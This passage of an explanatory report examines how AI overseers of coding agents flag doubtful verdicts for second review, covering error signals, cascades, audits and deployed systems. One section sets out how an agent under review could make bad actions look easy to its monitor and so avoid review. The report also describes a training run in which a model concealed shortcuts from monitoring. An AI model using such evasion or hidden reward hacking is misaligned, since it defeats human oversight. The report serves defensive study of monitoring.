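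| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own check of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors that the model repeated consistently. Its score fell below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, which gave them higher entropy than the repeated errors. The other signals don't depend on agreement between answers, so their loss of accuracy is more informative, though most of them remained useful.

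Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total. The models date from 2024 and gave short factual answers, so newer reasoning models may differ. A model could also write a long, hesitant trace each time and still reach the same wrong answer, so a repeated error isn't always a confident one. The study didn't measure trace length.

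### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi also used his two Qwen3 models to test whether reasoning itself makes errors more uniform. His collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong attempts at the problem, nₐ is the number that gave a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gives five wrong answers: 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Three attempts share an answer, so C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five had been 12, C would be 1, and a majority vote would have chosen 12.

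The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median rise of 0.13. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Models get fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, so part of the rise could have come from comparing different problems. But when Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

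Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which the model got fewer than half of its attempts right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. So an operator who switches reasoning on will probably have fewer errors to find, but agreement will be slightly worse at finding them. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one when reasoning was on, though even the lower figures would be good for an overseer.

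The index C is uninformative when a verdict can only be "allow" or "block". There is only one way to be wrong about a given command, so C is always 1. The relevant measure for such an overseer is the share of cases it gets wrong on every run. Althoubi had a measure of these unanimous errors but withdrew it because it depended too much on the model's overall accuracy.

### Other judges often make the same mistake

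A second model might detect errors that the first one missed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But these were factual questions, which have far more possible wrong answers than verdicts do, and studies of judges are much less encouraging.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev graded essays, chatbot replies and conversations against written criteria. The researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven human-graded datasets, 84 in total, and checked how three inexpensive language models had graded the same items. Those models gave Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been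 about 50%.

Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the comparison with three more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did no better. All three gave a verdict on 83 of the errors, and their median grade matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. An operator who sent these cases to the panel would have become more certain of the wrong verdict.

Some of these errors may not be real errors. Human graders had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 errors from sets with several graders, so the "right" grade was often a matter of opinion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), another study of Jev, found the same problem with answer keys. A person reviewed 26 factual answers on which both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had apparently given the wrong verdict, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the answer key.

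Faulty keys probably can't explain everything, because strong judges share so many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better reply in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the researchers' formula, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

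The errors of these leading models overlapped far less with those of small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and adding them to a panel of leading models doesn't necessarily improve its verdicts. The trio's majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for a panel of six leading models and five small ones.

### Answers fixed early in the reasoning

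A reasoning trace may contain little doubt because the model settled on its answer near the start. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) looked at image-based multiple-choice questions that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. They measured its preference among the options at the start of its reasoning and after each quarter. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead at every later check.

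The right option was slightly ahead on average before the reasoning began, but the wrong one had overtaken it a quarter of the way through. The image still helped the right option more than the wrong one, because the right option lost more support when Pan and colleagues replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture. The model had the evidence but gave more weight to what it had already written. An overseer could make the same mistake if it began its trace by describing a command as a routine cleanup.

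Early commitment isn't a warning sign in itself, because models also settle early on many answers that turn out to be right.

More reasoning doesn't always correct such an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open model 210 times, with various instructions, whether to walk or drive in an everyday situation where the right answer was to drive. The model chose to walk 194 times and to drive 10 times. Nine of the ten right answers came from runs with reasoning switched on, but those runs were still wrong 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the instructions. This is only one question, but an operator who reran it to look for disagreement would have found almost none.

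### Are confident errors only a minority?

Difficulty could still be a useful signal if most errors show signs of it, but whether confident errors are a minority depends on the judge. Li and colleagues calculated the share of each judge's wrong verdicts that were given with at least 90% confidence. RewardBench mostly tests ordinary preferences between two replies, while JudgeBench tests harder questions of correctness.

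| Judge | Confident share of errors, RewardBench | Confident share of errors, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

The reply is right for Jev, which was unsure about most of its errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was confident in most of its errors. A judge's confident verdicts aren't safer just because few of its errors are confident ones. On JudgeBench, 6.5% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6 Astra's. Confident errors are a small share of Jev's total because it also made many hesitant ones. These figures are based on confidence, and the share of errors with short traces could be quite different.

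Difficulty can be a useful signal even if some wrong verdicts show no sign of it, as long as there aren't too many. Suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, and 300 of the 1,000 show signs of difficulty. If 20 of the wrong verdicts show no such signs, rechecking the 300 finds the other 30, twice the 15 or so that rechecking 300 at random would find. But if 35 of the wrong verdicts show no signs of difficulty, rechecking the 300 finds only 15, which is no better than rechecking at random.

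Even in the good case, 20 errors remain among the 700 verdicts that nobody rechecks. If these include most of the wrongly allowed deletions, the operator has found more errors without preventing much harm.

### Random audits of easy verdicts

To find out how many wrong verdicts show no sign of difficulty, an operator has to check a random sample of the verdicts that gave no reason for doubt. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using an AI fact-checker for answers about heart disease. They had a stronger model recheck 300 claims that the fact-checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. A physician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

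| Accepted claims | Number | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by second model | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Undisputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 6.5 |

The second model's objections were a good signal, because disputed claims were wrong 27% of the time and undisputed ones 2%. Yet about two thirds of the estimated errors were among the undisputed claims, because there were many more of them. Without the random sample, the researchers would have known about only three errors. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only two wrong claims, and the true number of errors among the undisputed claims could plausibly be between 2 and 23.

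An operator can use the same design with trace length in place of the second model. They would audit a random sample of approvals with short traces and another of approvals with long ones, then multiply each sample's error rate by the total number of approvals in its group.

The samples need to be fairly large because serious errors are rare. If 100 randomly chosen quick approvals all turn out to be right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would mean about 21 wrong approvals among the 713 in OpenAI's illustrative count. Ruling out an error rate above 0.5% takes a sample of about 600 approvals with no mistakes.

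The auditor must also be able to notice what the overseer missed. A similar AI model may overlook the same fact, and so may a person who reads the overseer's reasoning before the user's request and the command. People also become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did after dozens of prompts. An operator can measure how often an auditor misses errors by mixing known bad commands into the audit. If the auditor catches only half of them, the real error rate is probably about twice what the audit found.

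## Can the agent under review change how hard its case looks?

An agent can probably change how hard its case looks, because the overseer reasons about material that the agent wrote. Researchers have deliberately shifted models' stated confidence and have made reasoning traces much longer. But no published study appears to have tested whether an agent could use such changes to keep a wrong verdict from reaching a second reviewer. Training can also weaken the signals unintentionally.

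### What the agent could gain

An agent that aims for approval benefits when a bad case looks easy, because the operator then accepts the overseer's first verdict. If an agent instead aims to exhaust the reviewers, it benefits when good cases look hard.

Suppose an overseer rules on 1,000 actions and wrongly approves 10. People can recheck 50 verdicts, and 6 of the 10 errors are among the 50 with the longest traces. If the agent makes 150 harmless actions look just as hard, without disguising any bad ones, reviewers must choose 50 of 200 hard-looking cases and will find only 1.5 of the 6 errors on average. However, the operator can see that the number of hard-looking cases has quadrupled, and may investigate.

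If the agent instead makes those six bad actions look easy to judge, reviewers find none of them, and the number of hard-looking cases falls only from 50 to 44, which an operator would hardly notice.

An agent can learn to make its case look easier without planning to. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever an action is allowed, and human reviewers block some of the bad actions that reach them. Training then favors any habit that makes bad actions look easy to the overseer, such as describing them in tidy, confident prose, even if the agent never sees a reasoning trace.

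### Which signals the agent can reach

The overseer writes its own trace, and the agent normally can't read or edit it. The agent affects only what the overseer reads, such as the command, the scripts the command runs and any accompanying explanation. This material can affect some signals more directly than others.

| Signal | What the agent's material has to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Give the overseer more to open and read | Longer traces cause delays |
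| Trace length | Give it more to read or work out | Many tests of lengthening, apparently none of error detection |
| Revisions and hedges | Give it reasons to doubt or recheck | Some needless rechecking on simple questions |
| Stated confidence | Change how sure it sounds | Tests in both directions |
| Agreement across runs | Push most runs to the same verdict | Held up better than other signals in one test |

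Length and time are the signals the agent under review can most easily change because, as in the letter-counting experiment, they depend on the amount of material as well as on doubt.

Agreement across runs is harder for the agent to change without also changing the verdict. To make a good action look disputed, the agent has to submit material that leads a fair share of the runs to "block", which risks getting the action blocked. But if the agent's material can lead the overseer to allow a bad action on every run, the high agreement makes the wrong approval look safe.

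### Tests on stated confidence and other measures

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower models' stated confidence, which would make good cases look hard. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 and tried to preserve each question's meaning. In the worst case, average confidence fell by 30%. In two sets of tests, the average fell by only 6 and 8 points. Confidence fell on just 29% and 42% of the questions in those sets, but by about 18 points where it did.

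The size of the drop depended heavily on how the model reported its confidence. In the first of those two sets, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by less than 1 point on each group of questions when it gave a single number with its answer, but by 7 to 14 points when it rated each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure. An operator who asks for more detailed confidence ratings may therefore get a signal that is easier to change.

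In the same two sets, 22% and 42% of the originally right answers also changed, as did 35% and 74% of the originally wrong ones. Wrong answers were still less stable than right ones, which mildly supports using agreement even under hostile conditions. Common defences mostly failed or made matters worse. But Obadinma and Zhu could see the model's confidence after each attempt, which an agent under review usually can't.

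In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 uncertainty measures separated right answers from wrong ones when adversarial prompts encouraged Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini to be confident. The prompts made many measures less reliable, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Measures that compare several sampled answers were less affected. Typos and earlier chat messages had little effect on most measures, so a signal that is robust to ordinary noise may still fail when an agent benefits from manipulating it.

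An agent could also make a fixed cutoff unreliable by changing the kind of case that reaches the overseer. Bakman and colleagues set cutoffs to catch a chosen share of Llama's wrong answers to trivia questions. When they based the cutoffs on other trivia questions, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points for semantic entropy and 17 for stated confidence. When they based the cutoffs on arithmetic problems, the average differences grew to 7 and 28 points.

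Both studies used older models that answered questions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current overseers.

### Trace length and revisions

Research on changing trace length mostly focuses on the resources that long traces use. *OverThink* (2025), for example, examines higher bills and delays to other requests. For revisions, the closest evidence is in studies cited by *CODE* (2026), where hostile inputs caused needless rounds of checking even on simple questions. Neither line of work appears to test whether trace length or the number of revisions still helps identify wrong answers after being changed in these ways.

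The length of a reasoning trace can change without any change in accuracy. *U-Space* showed this by padding traces, and *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) showed it by making traces much shorter with no loss of accuracy on easy tasks. An operator who monitored only the overseer's accuracy might therefore miss a change in length that had ruined the uncertainty signal.

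An agent seeking approval would benefit from shortening the reviewer's reasoning trace on a bad case. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), inputs can push models to reason too little or too much, and current models don't resist either well. But shortening the trace may be less reliable than lengthening it, because *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites cases where models kept reasoning despite instructions to answer directly.

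### How training can break the link

Operators pay for every token, so they have a reason to train an overseer to be brief. A penalty on length teaches a model to reason where more reasoning helps, which isn't always where it is most in doubt. Suppose an overseer gets equal numbers of three kinds of case, and a long trace costs it as much reward as a 5-point loss of accuracy:

| Kind of case | Right after short trace | Right after long trace | Trace without penalty | Trace with penalty |
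|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 97% | short | short |
| Hard but solvable | 70% | 90% | long | long |
| Hard and obscure | 55% | 57% | long | short |

Without the penalty, the overseer is right 81.3% of the time, and trace length predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.67. With the penalty, the overseer gives up quickly on obscure cases. Its accuracy barely changes, at 80.7%, but the AUROC falls to 0.40, so rechecking the longest traces would find fewer errors than rechecking at random. A developer who looked only at accuracy and cost would be satisfied with the result and miss the drop in AUROC.

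Training an overseer to escalate less could similarly make its stated confidence less reliable. If it must escalate any verdict with confidence below 80 and loses reward each time, it can get more reward by reporting 85 where it used to report 75, without judging any better.

The nearest real example is an accident at Google, though it involved a model doing tasks, not judging them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which developers penalized shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

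*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words associated with shortcuts. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent, so the penalty probably removed them in the first run.

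If shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260, and the unmentioned ones would have quadrupled from 112 to 459. Anyone counting words would still have seen a large improvement. Penalizing hesitation might likewise remove "maybe" from an overseer's traces without removing the doubtful verdicts.

Agreement can become less informative even if training never penalizes what the model writes. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO, makes rewarded answers more likely. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, start from a standard formula for the outcome:

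probability after training ∝ probability before × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose an overseer would allow a command in 60% of runs before training, and "allow" earns one unit more reward than "block" on cases like it. After training, the overseer allows it in 80% of runs if β is 1, 92% if β is 0.5 and 99% if β is 0.25. The runs agree more often even though the evidence about the command hasn't changed.

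Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Asking the models for their confidence or rewording the questions rarely did better than repeating them, which fits the idea that training had narrowed the range of answers. The researchers then altered harmless questions in ways meant to undo some of that narrowing. The best version reduced calibration error by an average of 15.8% relative to repetition, compared with 3.1% for the best existing method. Some of the lost uncertainty seems recoverable, but the gain is modest.

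Holding a model closer to its earlier behavior may lead it to write reasoning that doesn't faithfully reflect its actual reasoning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions a 2026 result from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a common penalty for drifting from the starting model had this effect.

Process signals may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. A stronger overseer might reach a verdict on a difficult case after writing only a few tokens.

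### Defences

An operator can limit what the overseer reads, as Anthropic does in Claude Code by hiding the agent's prose. This removes the easiest way to make a bad action sound routine, but it also removes honest explanations, which sometimes contain the fact that makes an action safe. The agent still writes the commands and scripts, which the overseer has to read. The operator can make padding less useful by comparing each trace only with traces for commands of similar size. If the number of hard-looking cases from one agent suddenly rises, that can be a reason to pause the agent instead of just adding the cases to the queue.

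Developers can remove the most direct pressure on the escalation trigger by keeping it out of training, so that neither model's reward depends on trace length, hedging or escalation. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An agent rewarded for getting actions through still gains when a bad one avoids a second review, so indirect pressure remains. The operator can at least hide the overseer's trace, confidence and cutoff from the agent, so that the agent can't test which wordings work.

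Random audits are harder to game, because an agent can't lower its chance of being picked by making a case look easy. Suppose the operator from the first example spends 20 of the 50 rechecks on random verdicts. Each action then has a 2% chance of a random check. A single bad deletion will almost certainly escape these checks, but if an agent takes 35 bad actions, there is about an even chance that a reviewer sees at least one.

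If the agent isn't manipulating anything, these audits reduce the number of errors found. Moving 20 reviews from the longest traces to random checks would miss about 2.4 of the 6 errors in those traces, and the random checks would find only about 0.2 errors. The audits are also slow to estimate the error rate. If the 1,000 verdicts are one day's work, the audits would find an error about once every five days, so an agent could make its bad cases look easy for weeks before the operator had enough evidence to tell.

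## What does sending the difficult cases to a second reviewer achieve?

Having a second reviewer recheck the verdicts that seem hardest to reach finds errors several times faster than rechecking at random, but with a signal of ordinary quality, most errors remain uncorrected. How many errors get corrected depends as much on the second reviewer as on the signal.

Suppose an overseer gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong, and a process signal has an AUROC of 0.75. This means that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a 75% chance of looking more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. To calculate the number of reviews, we can assume that the signal's values are normally distributed for both right and wrong verdicts, with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that the two averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart.

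The operator sets a cutoff that flags 5% of the right verdicts, or 490. That cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations above the average for right verdicts but only 0.69 above the average for wrong ones, so it also flags 24% of the wrong verdicts, or 49. A second reviewer who never errs would correct 49 errors in 539 reviews, compared with about 11 if the cases were chosen at random. But 151 errors would remain, and the error rate would fall only from 2% to 1.5%.

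The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger signal, and for a reviewer who catches only half of the errors in the cases they review.

| AUROC | Cases to review | Errors among them | Errors left, perfect reviewer | Errors left, reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 510 | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| 0.75 | 539 | 49 | 151 | 176 |
| 0.90 | 603 | 113 | 87 | 143 |

Reviewing more cases catches more errors, but each additional error takes more reviews to find. At an AUROC of 0.75, finding half of the errors takes about 1,770 reviews and finding 90% takes about 6,340.

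Second reviewers also make new mistakes. If the reviewer who catches half of the errors also wrongly reverses 5% of the 490 correct verdicts, they correct about 24 errors and add about 25, so the total barely changes. The reviews could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were dangerous approvals and the new ones were needless blocks.

### How good is a human second reviewer?

The worked example may be optimistic in assuming that the second reviewer catches half of the flagged errors. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the overseer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and allowed 116. Anthropic reports that human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the overseer allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). The testers therefore did worse on the commands where a second opinion was needed. With a 5% catch rate, the reviewer in the worked example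 would correct two or three of the 49 flagged errors.

The testers had no reason to suspect any particular prompt, though, whereas a second reviewer knows that an escalated case has been flagged. People do scrutinize some requests more than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, although many of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than dangerous.

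Careful reviewers miss a lot too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and beginners fixed 17%.

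Participants in this study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so the gap doesn't measure careful reading alone. Still, when a long trace from an automated overseer leads a person to recheck its verdict, as it perhaps should, a very quick sign-off from that person is probably a reason to trust the recheck less.

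Alertness also seems to fade quickly. When a task with a silent defect immediately followed one whose checks had visibly failed, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it matters here because even good triage produces mostly false alarms. In the worked example, the reviewer sees ten right verdicts for every wrong one.

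### Two deployed systems

Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both replace most permission prompts with an AI overseer. By November 2026, interactive sessions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode has two stages. A fast filter, with instructions to err towards blocking, answers with a single token. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model looks again at the same material, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together:

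| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overstepping actions allowed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the filter flagged for blocking, so it can only turn blocks into approvals. It removed nearly all of the false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions. The difference is only about five among the 52 real actions, but it was in the same direction in the larger synthetic test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer had recognized the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give it permission to overwrite the shared history.

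The filter approves each action with a single token, so its approvals can't be ranked by length, but disagreement between the two stages might be a usable signal. Anthropic's figures imply that the filter had flagged about 60% of the overstepping actions that were eventually allowed, but only about 8% of the ordinary actions that were. Using "flagged, then allowed" as a sign of a wrong approval would give an AUROC of about 0.76. This estimate rests on about nine wrong approvals, and Anthropic doesn't describe sending flagged-then-allowed cases to anyone.

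The system calls a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and if nobody is available, it ends the process. That rule detects an agent that keeps trying to do something the overseer won't allow, but not an overseer that is unsure. A wrong approval never counts towards either limit.

Better information has improved oversight, unlike extra reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks that got past Anthropic's overseer, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the overseer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved overseer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

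Codex Auto-review uses a reasoning model, GPT-5.4, at low effort. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of requests from real use inside OpenAI. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overstepping actions and 99.3% of actions that followed instructions planted by an attacker. In their illustrative count of 720 reviewed actions, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three, so the user saw three denied actions and none of the 713 approved ones. Because this overseer reasons, an operator could rank the approvals by the length of its reasoning trace, but Trębacz and colleagues report no test of whether that would find the mistaken ones.

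### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger model

The second reviewer can also be another model. In a cascade, a cheap judge gives a verdict on every case and passes its low-confidence cases to a stronger judge, whose verdict replaces the first. Li and colleagues built a cascade from Jev, the model that returns probabilities and no text, and GPT-6 Astra. In the first two tests below, the cascade accepted Jev's verdict whenever Jev's confidence was at least 0.9. The third test ran live on new material with stricter thresholds.

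| Test | Passed to GPT-6 | Jev alone right | GPT-6 alone right | Cascade right | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 25% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 65% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 67% |
| Two new workloads (570 pairs) | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

On RewardBench, the cascade beat both Jev and GPT-6 because they made different mistakes and Jev's tended to come with low confidence. On the harder material, the cascade roughly matched GPT-6 and saved less money, because Jev's confidence was low in most cases. Across 4,850 judgments, a cascade with a 0.9 confidence threshold was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for one that spent the same amount on randomly chosen cases.

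Rao and Callison-Burch found less benefit when Jev and a similar model graded work against written criteria. Their cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With more expensive second judges, the largest gain was 1.7 points. A second judge can help only on cases that the first gets wrong and the second gets right, and these judges mostly repeated each other's confident errors. A cascade can also reduce accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Althoubi reports that a cascade of three models scored 36% on hard science and mathematics questions, while the middle model alone scored 40%.

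A cascade is therefore mainly a way to get most of a strong judge's accuracy for less money. An operator who can afford to use the strong judge on every case usually gains little accuracy by having a weaker judge review the cases first.

An operator could also use confidence to weight votes instead of choosing cases for a second review. Althoubi tested this on the eight answers that each of his models gave to every question, giving more weight to answers that scored better on a signal such as length, token probability or hedging. He compared seven such methods with a plain majority vote for every model and benchmark. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after he corrected for multiple comparisons. Before correction, five did, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

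The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so it could rarely improve on it. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. This is consistent with the results for cascades, because reweighting reuses eight answers from one model, whereas a cascade adds a second judge that may be right where the first is wrong. Althoubi didn't test using the signals to choose which cases to pass on.

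### Doubtful cases that a reviewer can't settle

A case can look difficult because the judge lacks knowledge or because competent people disagree about it. A second reviewer can supply missing knowledge, but when competent people disagree, the reviewer's verdict only adds another opinion.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated the two using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how those people would split. Lail then used the zero to ten human labels already available for each pair to estimate how far off the prediction could be, and sent the tenth of pairs with the highest estimates for more labels.

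Choosing pairs by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, which also counts real disagreement. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so the more elaborate method hasn't yet shown a clear advantage over this simpler one on real data.

In a second experiment, the same model predicted the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Escalating the dice for which it stated low confidence did no better than escalating at random. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally far off in both cases.

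Operators of command overseers face both kinds of case. Verdicts on a command may flip between runs because the policy doesn't say whether agents may delete shared branches, as Gomes and McPeak often found. Rewriting the policy then settles all similar commands, while asking a reviewer settles only one.

### What a guarantee covers

Some escalation methods offer a mathematical guarantee on the error rate among verdicts that nobody rechecks. The operator sets the highest acceptable rate, and the method uses labelled cases to find an escalation threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit.

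In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with the strictest confidence threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step, they count how many labelled cases the threshold accepts and how many of those verdicts disagree with people. From these counts they calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible, and they stop loosening before it exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10%, the operator accepts a one-in-ten risk of exceeding it, and a threshold accepts 100 labelled cases. At most five of those verdicts may disagree with people. Six would be too many, because a true rate slightly above 10% would produce six or fewer disagreements more than one time in ten.

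*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler rule. With a 10% error target, each accepted verdict that is wrong adds 0.9 to a running total, and each one that is right subtracts 0.1. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. The margin of 1 leaves room for the next, unseen case, which can add at most 0.9. A threshold that accepts 100 cases therefore passes only if nine or fewer are wrong.

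SCOPE can be more lenient because its guarantee is weaker. Its error rate stays under the target on average over all the sets of labelled cases an operator might have drawn, so an operator with an unlucky set can exceed the target. With the other method, at least nine sets in ten give a threshold that meets the target.

Both methods worked in tests on preferences between two replies or summaries. With 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement with people, Jung and colleagues' cascade of three older models met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 alone, with the loosest threshold that looked good enough, met it in 47.5%. However, the cascade gave no verdict on 44% of the cases, which somebody else would have to judge. In SCOPE's tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26.9% of one set of chatbot comparisons. With a 10% error target, SCOPE accepted only a quarter of the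 model's verdicts, and 9.7% of those were wrong. With a 5% target, it accepted about 2%.

An operator could use trace length as the signal, since the guarantees don't depend on the signal's quality. If the signal is poor, the method accepts few verdicts. The guarantees also cover confident errors, as long as the people who label the cases notice them.

Such guarantees require a lot of labelled data when errors are rare. To certify with Jung and colleagues' method that at most one accepted approval in 1,000 is wrong, an operator would need about 2,300 labelled approvals with no mistakes. SCOPE's rule would need 1,000. The guarantees also limit only the share of errors, so wrongly allowing a database to be deleted counts the same as needlessly blocking an action.

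The guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This suggests that it can handle ordinary changes in the cases, but those chatbots weren't trying to make their replies look easy to judge. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behavior by models as one thing that could invalidate their guarantee.

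### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

A cutoff that works for one overseer can fail for another, even when the signal ranks both overseers' verdicts equally well. Suppose one overseer typically uses 2,000 tokens when right and 3,000 when wrong, and another uses twice as many on every case. Length has the same AUROC for both, but a cutoff of 2,500 tokens, which works for the first overseer, would escalate most of the second one's correct verdicts.

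Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one family of models and applied it to another. In five of the six transfers, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86, close to that of a combination fitted on the target family itself. Calibration worsened much more. On Olmo-3, the combination fitted on Gemma-3 had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the one fitted on Olmo-3.

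A signal can even reverse direction. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer's tokens was associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer before it writes those tokens, so their probability reflects the strength of that commitment.

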